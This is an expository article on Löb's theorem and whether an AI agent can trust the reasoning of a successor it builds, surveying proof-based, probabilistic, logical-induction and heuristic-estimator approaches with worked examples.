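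If a model's beliefs are all the statements to which it gives a high enough probability, they may still not be closed under deduction. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and the threshold for belief is 95%. The model believes of each ticket that it will lose, since each has a 99% chance of losing, yet it also believes that some ticket will win. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) gives the special conditions under which beliefs defined by a threshold are closed. They can be closed, for example, when one possibility is more likely than all the others together. In the lottery, where every outcome is equally likely, the threshold would have to be above 99%, and the model would then believe only what is certain.

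Axiom 4 requires a believer to know what it believes. A model's account of its own beliefs is itself an output, and it is not guaranteed to match the model's other outputs. If someone had asked the nine models beforehand whether they accept the kind of inference they later wrote, they would presumably have answered no.

These failures block the derivation, so Löb's theorem does not show that a language model cannot trust its copy. But they also give the model no reason to trust its copy. If a successor's acceptance of A and of "if A then B" does not help predict whether it will accept B, its parent has less to go on than A1 had. The parent must instead ask how often the successor's judgements will be right, a question that is hard to state precisely but that evidence can help answer. The nine models could spot their own errors when they looked at one step at a time, which suggests that a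 copy could be a useful checker, even though nobody should accept its proofs without verifying them.

The conditions also matter less than a list of failures suggests. Löb's proof has ten lines, so a model that writes long mathematical proofs can certainly follow it, even if it doesn't draw every consequence of its beliefs. If the model took as a premise that all its conclusions are true, the argument would lead it to conclude anything at all. A sensible model would reject that premise and hold that its conclusions are mostly true. A designer can also restore all three conditions by attaching a formal proof checker to the model and letting the model act only on what the checker accepts. The relevant beliefs are then the checker's theorems, which meet the conditions just as A1's do.

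### Giving up knowledge of one's own beliefs

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* describes agents designed so that one condition of Löb's theorem fails. Ahrenbach keeps self-referential sentences because he wants agents that can reason about them, as people can. He also keeps distribution and necessitation, but drops Axiom 4 for both knowledge and belief. His agents may therefore know something without knowing that they know it, and may believe something without believing that they do. He also leaves out the axiom that an agent always knows what it does not know, because Axiom 4 follows from it in the usual logics of knowledge.

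Ahrenbach replaces it with a weaker link between belief and knowledge, which he calls Reasonable Belief. If an agent believes S, it does not also believe that it doesn't know S. A person who thinks "it will rain, but I don't know that it will" violates this rule. He rejects a stronger rule, Overconfident Belief, under which an agent that believes S also believes that it knows S. Since knowing implies believing, the agent would then believe that it believes S, which would bring back Axiom 4. A second version of the logic weakens the link further, requiring only that an agent that believes S does not know that it doesn't know S.

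In theory, the agent still has a good deal of trust in its own reasoning. The logic keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows this axiom. The agent also believes that it holds no contradictory beliefs, which KD45, the standard logic of belief, cannot allow when there are self-referential sentences.

The knowledge half of the design, however, is inconsistent by the five-line argument about d if its language includes a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". When □ means "the agent knows", line 1 is an axiom of the logic and line 5 follows by its rule of necessitation. Ahrenbach proves that his logics do not yield Löb's theorem, but the contradiction does not depend on that theorem. Removing the contradiction would require restricting the truth axiom or the rule that an agent knows everything the logic proves.

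The belief half contains no axiom that beliefs are true, so this argument does not apply to it, and it is still useful for some tasks. In the register task, suppose A1 believes that a copy of itself would notice whenever a pair of numbers has the wrong sum or product, and that the copy holds no contradictory beliefs. A1 can then conclude that the copy will never believe a wrong pair is right, and can approve it. This reasoning works only if the copy would notice every failure. If the goal were for a bridge to survive the winter, the copy could mistakenly believe that a weak design is strong without believing anything that contradicts it, so A1's belief that the copy is consistent would not help.

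A designer also cannot drop Axiom 4 at will. An agent that believes whatever it has derived from written axioms by written rules can look up its derivations and check them, and Axiom 4 follows from that ability. A Löb-safe agent therefore needs a source of beliefs other than a mechanical proof system, and Ahrenbach's logic does not specify one.

### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Another criticism is that the mathematics is correct but creates no obstacle. Any agent that acts on its reasoning already relies on it. For example, A1 writes 2 and 6 once it has a proof, without first proving that PA is sound. So an agent that uses any logic must also believe that its proofs fit the world, and this belief lies outside the logic. Symbols mean nothing until something connects them with objects, and no set of rules for symbols can guarantee that the connection is right. A chess program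 that lacks the rule for castling will reason validly but reach false conclusions about real games. On this view, any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself is a bad one, and A1 should treat a proof in PA the same way whoever found it, so it can accept A0's proofs as it accepts its own.

Defenders of the model reply that this outside belief doesn't help, whether or not the agent uses it as a premise. With the belief as a premise, the agent reasons in an enlarged theory, PA+1, and can approve agents that use PA but not agents that share the belief, which is the same problem the learner had. If the belief is not a premise and doesn't affect how the agent decides, the theorem still applies to A1, which still refuses to build A0. Relying on a logic also differs from endorsing it. An agent relies on PA by acting on one proof at a time, once it has the proof, but building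 a successor requires it to judge in advance all the proofs the successor may act on.

The critics could answer that both agents hold the outside belief but accept only proofs in PA. This makes A0 a safe assistant, since A1 can act on any theorem A0 reports, but it leaves open whether A0 may act for itself and build further agents. If A0's decisions rest only on PA, A0 cannot approve an agent like itself. If they also rest on the outside belief, A1 has to vouch for that belief too. The critics are right that nobody needs to prove a logic sound to use it, and a designer may write an action rule that uses this fact. But the obstacle goes away only if the rule also covers successors that use the same rule.

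Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* gives a precise rule of this sort. Weaver adds to PA a notion of assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. From S, the agent may infer that S is assertible. It may not infer S from the assertibility of S, because that would amount to full self-trust and lead to a contradiction. Weaver also stops assuming that "S or not S" always holds for sentences about assertibility. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

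In Weaver's system, an agent can act on a proof that a sentence is assertible as well as on a proof of the sentence itself. This solves several puzzles that simpler rules leave open. Suppose an agent has proved "either the action is safe, or there is a proof that it is safe". It should go ahead, but it hasn't proved either half. Each half implies that the action's safety is assertible, so the agent may act. It may also act when it knows that a proof exists but would need an astronomical number of pages to write it out.

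The difficulty returns when the successor acts on the same wider rule. Suppose the successor, A0, acts on proofs that an action's success is assertible. A1 can show only that the success of whatever A0 does is assertibly assertible, one more layer than A0 needed. If A1's rule allows two layers, it can build A0, but A0 allows only one layer and can build only agents that allow none. The number of layers falls with each successor, just as the number of added axioms falls in the series from PA+3 to PA. A rule that allows any number of layers does not help, because A1 could then show only that some number suffices, without being able to say which.

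### Proofs of limited length

Real agents also stop searching for proofs at some point. If A1 knows A0's limit, it could in principle check every proof that A0 might find, but this would mean repeating all of A0's possible work. A much shorter method exists. In the 1980s, the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that theories such as PA can prove "no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction" in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n, whereas the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially. A limited agent can therefore justify trusting another's limited reasoning with far less computation than redoing it would take, so the assumption of unlimited computation matters more than it seems to.

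The limit on proof length may still shrink with each successor. If proving that proofs of up to n symbols are safe takes more than n symbols, an agent limited to proofs of n symbols can approve only successors with a smaller limit. Whether this happens depends on the proof system and how the agents search. A safety proof of this kind also covers only one limit, which A1 knows beforehand. A self-improving machine is supposed to search for longer proofs as it acquires better hardware, so A1 would prefer a guarantee that holds however far the limit rises.

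Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns guarantees of this wider kind. Critch (2016) presented it as a version of the theorem for reasoners with bounded resources, and Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, gives theorem provers and software for formal verification as examples of the systems it covers. Write □ₙS for "S has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose that the theory proves, for all k beyond some point,

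□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

Then there is a possibly later point beyond which the theory proves p(k) for all k.

For example, let p(k) be "writing k and 5 to the registers achieves the goal". This is false for every k, because the sum is 8 only when k is 3, and the product is then 15. Suppose A1 could prove that, for every k, if A0 finds a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, A1's theory would then prove p(k) for every sufficiently large k. PA refutes that, so A1's theory cannot prove the guarantee if it is consistent. PA can prove the guarantee for any single value of k, but not for all k at once when f(k) keeps rising.

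The objection that real agents are bounded therefore succeeds only for machines whose bounds stay fixed. The theorem applies only beyond some point, which a practical machine may never reach. It also covers only formal proofs, so it doesn't apply to a neural network that reaches its conclusions without them.

Critch developed the theorem to show that self-reference can help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Barasz and five colleagues (2014) had studied programs that read each other's source code and use the logic of provability to decide whether to cooperate. Some of these programs cooperate with each other without being identical, and never cooperate with a program that defects. According to MIRI, some readers objected that the methods were infinitary and relied on imaginary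 devices such as halting oracles, which can determine whether any program will ever stop.

Critch's programs need no such devices. Each one searches for proofs up to a certain length that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies cooperate when their limits are large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. This is the premise of the bounded theorem, which then yields such a proof. Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that Pudlák's earlier work was nearly enough, but that his own agents often refer to the lengths of proofs about them. The success does not automatically extend to every similar result. In 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved.

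The two cooperating programs do not solve A1's problem, because they justify an expectation about only one named action, whereas A1 needed to justify one about every action A0 might choose.

### Two kinds of agent that approve their successors without end

Proof-based agents can continue the chain of successors even with fixed axioms and unlimited computation, if the designer chooses the agents' theory and goals carefully. Two constructions show how, and both leave the agents with peculiar beliefs.

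Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with an axiom that the next is sound if a certain condition holds. In one version, Tₙ contains PA and the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is sound if none of the first n candidate proofs yields a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that uses Tₙ can check those n candidates, find no contradiction, and approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. Each theory is a little weaker than the one before, but if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this can continue forever.

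The odd belief is that ZFC is inconsistent. By an argument like Gödel's, adding the assumption that the series never ends would make any theory in it inconsistent. Each theory therefore proves that a long enough search will find a contradiction in ZFC, but also proves, for any particular number of candidates, that the search will not have succeeded by then. An agent whose goal is for the registers to eventually hold 2 and 6 could, for example, build a machine that writes these numbers as soon as it finds a contradiction in ZFC. The agent would have a proof that the plan works, but the machine would run forever. Goals of the form "this never happens" are safer, because a consistent theory that includes PA cannot prove "this never happens" when it is false, provided a machine could detect any violation.

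Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism gives every agent the same theory. The name comes from a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. Fallenstein adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps.

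Suppose such an agent uses one safe step to build a copy. The copy will act only if it has proved that the next κ steps are safe. By the added axiom, the parent may conclude that κ − 1 of those steps really are safe. Counting the building step, the parent has shown that κ steps are safe, as required. If κ is zero, it had nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the copy, and the copy can approve another by the same argument, without running out of axioms.

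The theory is true whatever number κ stands for, so an action that is provably safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps. The agent cannot prove this. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than zero, because the added axiom would then let it prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that its guarantee covers no steps at all. It also cannot prove that a project needing ten steps will be finished within κ steps, so the construction suits an agent that must keep something safe much better than one that must complete a task.

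## Does the obstacle return when beliefs are probabilities or heuristic estimates?

Both constructions keep proof, and their agents need peculiar beliefs to approve successors without end. Critics of the model usually prefer to give up proof, since people hold most of their beliefs with some degree of confidence, and an agent that is 99.9% confident in its copy's reasoning seems not to need the soundness schema. But such an agent still has beliefs about its own beliefs, and self-reference can cause trouble there too. How much trouble it causes there doesn't depend on the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

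### Trusting one's later opinions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a probabilistic form of self-trust, the reflection principle. It concerns a person's credence in a statement S, which is the probability she gives it. On the supposition that her later credence in S will be x, her credence now should also be x:

P_now(S | P_later(S) = x) = x

For x = 1, this comes close to "if I later become certain of S, then S is true", which is the soundness schema with certainty in place of proof.

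Suppose an engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of surviving the winter. Tomorrow she will see the result of a load test, which will move her credence to either 80% or 20%. If she trusts the test and her own reading of it, then her credence today that the bridge will survive, given that she will be at 80% tomorrow, is 80%. The same holds for 20%. So her credence today is the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected her credence to rise on average, she should already have raised it.

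The reverse does not hold, because a reasoner can expect no error on average and still have no trust in its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose the engineer expects to learn tomorrow whether the bridge will survive, and then to believe the opposite. She expects to end at 0% or 100% with equal chances, so the average is still 50%. But if she becomes certain that the bridge will survive, it will fall.

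Van Fraassen's principle should fail when the later credence comes from something other than learning. In William Talbott's example, someone who ate spaghetti tonight is certain of it, but in a year she may have forgotten and remember only that she eats spaghetti one night in ten. Her credence that she ate it tonight will then be 10%, but that gives her no reason to doubt it now. In David Christensen's example, someone is about to take a drug that convinces people they can fly. She should not infer from her future confidence that she will be able to fly.

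Defenders can restrict the principle to people who expect to forget nothing and to respond sensibly to evidence. For an agent that rewrites itself, this restriction assumes what the agent has to judge, which is whether the rewritten version will respond sensibly to evidence.

The principle can fail even for a reasoner that makes no mistakes and is not affected by drugs or forgetting. Let L be the sentence "tomorrow at ten, your credence in L will be below 30%". If you suppose that your credence in L will be 20%, then L is true, so your credence now, given that supposition, should be 100%. If you suppose that it will be 60%, then L is false, and your credence now, given that supposition, should be 0%. The principle fails in the same way for every x from 0 to 1.

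### "You assign me less than 30%"

Knowledge of one's present probabilities runs into a similar sentence. Let P be a reasoner's probability assignment, and let L now be equivalent to "you assign L less than 30%":

L ↔ P(L) < 0.3

If the language has a symbol for the reasoner's probability function P, Gödel's diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) is below 30%." Suppose the reasoner obeys the laws of probability and always knows its own probabilities exactly. If P(L) is below 30%, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore certain of L, so P(L) must be 100%. If P(L) is 30% or more, the reasoner is certain that L is false, so P(L) must be 0%. Both cases are contradictory, so a reasoner that obeys the laws of probability cannot always know its own probabilities exactly.

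In 2013 Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, worked with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz on a weaker requirement, probabilistic reflection. A reasoner with this property has beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any small margin. For every sentence S and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

The range from a to b can be as narrow as one likes, but P(S) must lie strictly inside it. If P(L) were 0.2, the reasoner would be certain that P(L) lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and therefore certain of L. If P(L) were 0.6, it would be certain that P(L) lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and therefore certain that L is false. But if P(L) is exactly 0.3, neither argument applies, because no range that ends at 0.3 has P(L) strictly inside it. The reasoner is certain that P(L) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and assigns a probability of 30% to P(L) being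 below 0.3. Its probability for L is also 30%, which is consistent because L is true exactly when P(L) is below 0.3.

A graph shows why a consistent value has to exist. The horizontal axis shows the possible values of P(L), and the vertical axis shows the probability of L for a reasoner that knows P(L) to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. The line stays at 1 until P(L) reaches 0.3, and at 0 after that. At 0.3, the reasoner's knowledge doesn't settle L, so any probability from 0 to 1 is possible and a vertical line joins the two parts. The graph must therefore cross the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, at 0.3. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz used a fixed-point theorem to make the same kind of argument for all sentences at once.

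MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. An exact definition of truth would allow a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which produces a contradiction. Probabilities avoid the contradiction because they leave room for an error smaller than any positive fraction.

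### A reasoner that is certain of its own soundness

A reasoner with probabilistic reflection is certain of "if P(S) = 1, then S" for every sentence S. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving every instance of the corresponding soundness schema, "if PA proves S, then S". If P(S) is 1, the reasoner is certain of S and therefore of the conditional. If P(S) is less than 1, some fraction b lies between P(S) and 1. By reflection, the reasoner is certain that P(S) is below b, so it is certain that P(S) is not 1 and that the conditional is true. When S is 0 = 1, this means the reasoner is certain that it does not assign probability 1 to a contradiction.

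Löb's proof fails here because this reasoner does not satisfy necessitation, the condition that whenever a reasoner concludes something, it also concludes that it has concluded it. Let U be equivalent to "P(U) is less than 1". If P(U) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of U, so P(U) would be 1, which is a contradiction. P(U) must therefore be 1. But because U is equivalent to "P(U) is less than 1", the reasoner is also certain, falsely, that it is not certain of U.

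The reasoner therefore trusts itself completely, but in this case the trust is misplaced because U is false. The error is tiny in one sense, since the reasoner is also certain that P(U) exceeds 0.999999, or any other fraction below 1. It is wrong only in believing that P(U) falls short of 1 by a gap smaller than every positive fraction.

Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is. The answer also changes when beliefs are probabilities. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) is 1". If P(H) is less than 1, the reflection principle makes the reasoner certain of that, so P(H) is 0. But the principle also allows P(H) to be 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began with an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem for sentences of this kind.

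*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) raises the related hope that a theory might recommend all its own theorems at probability 1 without contradicting Gödel's theorems, because a probability of 1 does not entail truth. Weaver's assertibility relies on a similar gap, since his agent is not allowed to infer S from the assertibility of S. U is an example of a sentence that can be endorsed in this way without being true.

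Another approach keeps exact self-knowledge but limits where it applies. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore argues for stating the principle with a truth predicate: if it is true that S has probability x, then the reasoner is certain that S has probability x. Her proposal builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false, so the principle does not apply to a sentence like L.

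### What probabilistic reflection costs

No program can calculate the probabilities of such a reasoner, even approximately. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* makes this point about every probability assignment that respects first-order logic, with or without reflection. Suppose a program could calculate P(S) to within 0.1 for every S. A second program could then answer "yes" when the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. Let D be equivalent to "the second program answers no to D". If the second program answers no to D, PA can prove that it does by following the calculation, and therefore proves D. Then P(D) is 1, so the program answers yes. If it answers yes, PA refutes D in the same way, so P(D) is 0 and the program answers no. Both cases are contradictory, so neither program exists.

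The reasoner can also be certain of every case of a general statement without being certain of the statement itself. For each whole number n above zero, it is certain that P(L) is greater than 0.3 − 1/n. But it gives only 70% to the claim that this holds for every n, because that claim amounts to "P(L) is at least 0.3", the negation of L. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the probability of an "every n" statement should equal the limit, as k grows, of the probability that the first k cases all hold. L shows that a reasoner with probabilistic reflection cannot meet this condition.

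Gaifman's condition is very demanding. If arithmetic has its usual interpretation, an assignment that satisfies the condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, as *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves. The condition matters for A1, which needs a claim about every action A0 might take. Certainty about each of finitely many actions gives certainty about all of them, but with infinitely many actions this can fail unless the condition holds.

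To illustrate the drawback, suppose somebody should press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. One agent is on duty each day, all the agents share the same P, and an agent presses the button only if it is not certain that a later agent will. Let E(n) be the statement "somebody presses the button on day n or later".

1. Suppose P(E(n)) is less than 1 for some n.
2. Then P(E(n+1)) is also less than 1, because E(n+1) implies E(n).
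3. By probabilistic reflection, the agents are certain that P(E(n+1)) is less than 1.
4. That is the condition under which the agent on day n presses, so they are certain that it presses, and P(E(n)) is 1.

This contradicts the first line, so P(E(n)) is 1 for every n. Every agent is certain that a later agent will press, and no agent ever does.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar argument for agents that consult an idealized device that can answer questions about programs that themselves use the device. It adds that Christiano's logic fails the same test. Proof-based systems have a similar problem. According to a write-up from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if each theory in an endless series extends PA and proves the next one sound, the theories can be true only of structures that contain infinitely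 large numbers besides the ordinary ones. In such a structure, somebody could press the button on an infinitely distant day.

A deadline removes the problem. If the button stops working after day 100, the agent on day 100 cannot expect anyone to press it later, so it presses, and the earlier agents are right to leave the pressing to it. The failure without a deadline may still matter for real machines, because tiling agents are meant to continue without end and projects without deadlines are commonly put off, though one can reasonably doubt how much an infinite problem shows about them.

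### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that computes probabilities for mathematical sentences and revises them every day as new proofs arrive. The definition treats these probabilities as prices, so a share in a sentence S costs P(S) dollars and pays one dollar if S proves to be true. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares in response to the prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. The prices must obey the laws of probability only in the limit, not on any particular day, so the argument about the two programs does not apply.

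A logical inductor acquires a limited trust in proof. Suppose PA is consistent and a program searches it for a contradiction. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to "the search will succeed within 2ⁿ steps". These probabilities tend to zero as n grows, and the same holds if any other computable limit replaces 2ⁿ. But the probability of "the search will eventually succeed" stays above zero even in the limit, because this cannot be disproved in PA, so the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

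It also handles sentences like L. For each day n, let Lₙ be equivalent to "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 30 cents". If the price stayed at 25 cents, every Lₙ would be true, and a trader could buy shares and collect a dollar on each. If it stayed at 35 cents, every Lₙ would be false, and a trader could profit by selling worthless shares. The price therefore tends to 30 cents, so close that the inductor cannot predict which side it will fall on.

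The self-trust theorem concerns later prices. It uses a soft threshold instead of a sharp one. For a threshold p and a small width δ, let the weight w be 0 if the later price of S is at most p, and 1 if it is above p + δ. In between, w rises in a straight line. Let 1(S) be 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false. With E_now for the inductor's expectation today, the theorem states that

E_now[1(S) × w] ≳ p × E_now[w]

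The symbol ≳ allows a shortfall that tends to zero as the days pass. Roughly, conditional on its later assigning S a probability above p, the inductor already assigns S a probability of at least p. The theorem applies to any sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write down efficiently.

Suppose p is 0.70 and δ is 0.10, and the inductor has these expectations about the later price.

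| Later price of S | Chance today | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 40% | 0 |

The expected weight is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the left side of the inequality should be at least about 0.35. If the inductor expects each later price to match the chance that S is true, the left side is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.455, and the inequality holds. If it assigned S only a 40% chance of being true in the cases with a high later price, the left side would be 0.20, and the inequality would fail.

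In outline, the theorem holds because a trader could profit from any lasting failure of the inequality. Consider a contract that gives its holder w shares in S for p × w dollars, with both due on the later day, when the weight w is known. If the inequality kept failing by five cents, the trader could collect five cents each time for accepting the contract. If the weight turns out to be zero, the trader keeps the five cents. If the later price is 95 cents, the trader pays 70 cents for a share and sells it at once for 95. The weight is above zero only when the later price is above p, so the trader never loses on the contract, and its gains would grow without limit.

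The trader never has to find out whether S is true, so the theorem only relates the inductor's present opinion to its later one. Other results have to show that the later opinion is reliable. One result is that the inductor is calibrated: about 80% of sentences priced near 80% are true, provided that the share of true ones converges, which it does not always do. *Logical Induction* describes sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a group depends on the same unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50% is right for each group before anyone knows its digit, but the inductor can then be wrong in the same direction on a very large number of sentences in a row.

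The soft threshold is necessary because of sentences like L, which is equivalent to "the later price of L will be below 0.3". Suppose the inductor gives a 70% chance to the later price being slightly above 0.3. With a sharp threshold at 0.3, the left side of the inequality is zero, since L is false whenever the price is higher, and the right side is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the inequality fails. Now let the threshold have a width of 0.1 and suppose the later price is within 0.001 of 0.3. The weight is then at most 0.01, and the right side is at most 0.0021. The failure that defeats van Fraassen's exact principle is therefore reduced to an error of at most 0.0021, which shrinks further as the price approaches 0.3.

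A proof-based agent can approve only successors with weaker theories, but a logical inductor learns to trust later versions of itself that have seen more proofs and computed for longer. However, all these guarantees concern the long run, and nobody has a useful bound on how long the inductor takes to become reliable. One could replace its prices for the first million days with random numbers and it would still meet the definition, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a million days. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that has to judge one successor this week. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* also notes that the known algorithm wastes resources and does not choose what to compute.

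### Arguments that later arguments can overturn

A logical inductor trusts whatever methods have predicted well so far. Mathematicians also have reasons for expecting a statement to be true before they can prove it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use pairs of primes that differ by two as an example. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and of x + 2 are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. The argument is defeasible, meaning that further considerations can overturn it. The same reasoning about x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

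A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and gives its best estimate in light of them. Suppose someone gives it an argument that a convincing argument for S exists, but not the convincing argument itself. An estimator that trusts itself would already raise its estimate for S. In an appendix they describe as "even more ungrounded speculation", Christiano and colleagues suggest that Löb's theorem does not seem to rule out this kind of self-trust. The estimator treats the existence of an argument as a reason to believe S, which other reasons can outweigh. It does not have to give a high probability to the conditional "if a convincing argument for S exists, then S", the premise Löb's proof uses.

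They apply the idea to the consistency of the set theory ZFC. At first an estimator might expect a contradiction, because there are infinitely many possible proofs and each has some chance of reaching one. But ZFC proves that every finite set of its axioms can be proved consistent in ZFC. A self-trusting estimator could therefore conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent. Because there are only countably many such sets, it could also conclude that all of them are almost surely consistent, and so is ZFC. A contradiction found later would overturn this conclusion.

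The last step goes from each case to all cases, and this step fails for a reasoner with probabilistic reflection. An estimator would need to do better. It is also unclear how much weight an estimator should give to the existence of an argument. If it applies the rule almost mechanically, someone might present Löb's ten lines as a heuristic argument for any statement A, and also for its negation. The estimator would have to recognise that neither argument carries any weight. A defeasible rule makes this possible, but we would need a worked-out estimator to confirm that it happens.

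Some self-doubt would remain in any case. Suppose an opponent presents any arguments it likes about a sentence, and a defender then replies. Let V be a sentence equivalent to "the defender cannot always bring the estimate for V as close to 1 as it likes". Christiano and colleagues expect V to be true and the defender to reach only 1 − ε, where ε is the probability the estimator still assigns to its own method being unsound. They see no similar obstacle to the more modest aim that no true sentence ends up permanently at zero.

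### The search for an estimator

So far nobody has found a satisfactory heuristic estimator. The 2022 paper lists six properties that one should have and reports that no known estimator had all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5. Before the estimator is given the proof about √102, its estimate of its next estimate should also be 90.5. That proof shows the digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78. The property that the estimate of the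 next estimate equals the current one is called iterated estimation, and it is the counterpart of the engineer's credence matching the average of her later ones.

Iterated estimation therefore has the same weakness and does not rule out a reasoner that expects to learn the truth and believe the opposite. A stronger property, error orthogonality, does rule this out. It requires the later error (truth minus estimate), multiplied by any estimate the reasoner will have by then, to average zero. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and the later estimate is always the opposite. If the truth is 1, the later estimate is 0 and the product is 0. If the truth is 0, the later estimate is 1, the error is −1 and the product is −1. The average is −0.5, so this reasoner violates error orthogonality.

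Neither property is much help in building an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that returns the present estimate whenever the question is about the estimator's own later estimate. The estimator would then meet the formal condition for self-trust even if its estimates were unreliable. Christiano and colleagues wanted the property to follow from the way the estimator treats arguments in general.

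Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external standard, accuracy, under which errors must average out over a known distribution of problems. This ran into difficulties even in two simple settings. For products of normally distributed variables, they showed that combining estimates linearly and accurately is #P-hard, which makes an efficient method very unlikely. The second setting was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all such choices. The accurate combination of three simple estimates is sometimes negative for a table with no negative entries, even though the permanent of such a table cannot be negative. A more natural combination avoids this but is not accurate. They concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute and that they had no satisfactory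 formal property to offer.

The work is aimed at neural networks, and one proposed use resembles A1's problem. Suppose a slow network is trustworthy, and a fast one has learned to give similar answers on the training data. A heuristic argument might explain why the two agree. On a new kind of input, the estimator would use that explanation and the fast network's internal calculations to predict the slow network's answer. If the explanation no longer applied, the prediction could differ from the fast network's answer, and this difference would alert the user. The method would give the user a reason to trust the fast network beyond its record of passed tests, but the estimator it needs does not yet exist.

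### How much of A1's difficulty remains

If A1 and A0 reason with probabilities, A1 can trust A0's reasoning without regarding it as weaker than its own. This removes the forced decline in reasoning strength from one generation to the next, at least for belief. Whether such agents would also approve their successors depends on their values and how they make decisions.

Exact self-knowledge remains impossible, but this makes very little difference in the register task. Whether 3 and 5 meet the goal does not depend on A1's exact probability for anything, so no sentence like L comes up. The small error in A1's self-knowledge could matter if someone who could read its code offered it bets on its own probabilities.

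The obstacle returns fully for claims about an unlimited future. An agent with probabilistic reflection can be certain that its successors will eventually finish a task even though none of them ever does, much as a proof-based agent in an endless series can wait for a contradiction that never comes. Logical inductors have a computable form of self-trust, but with no guarantee of when it becomes reliable. No known theorem rules out self-trust for heuristic estimators, but there is no working example of it either.

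## What changes when the goal is a utility function or a learned disposition instead of a sentence?

An agent can trust a successor's beliefs and still have reason not to build it, because the successor may have a different goal. In the tiling model, the goal is a sentence, and the agent must prove that its action makes the sentence true. Most theories of rational choice instead use a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Learned systems usually have neither, only tendencies that training has left in their parameters.

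### Accepting a proof from a stranger

Once A1 has checked a proof that 2 and 6 meet the goal, it doesn't matter who found the proof. Even if a malicious stranger found it and knows a great deal that A1 doesn't, nothing A1 could learn later would stop 2 and 6 from adding up to 8. This is monotonic reasoning, in which new information never overturns a conclusion.

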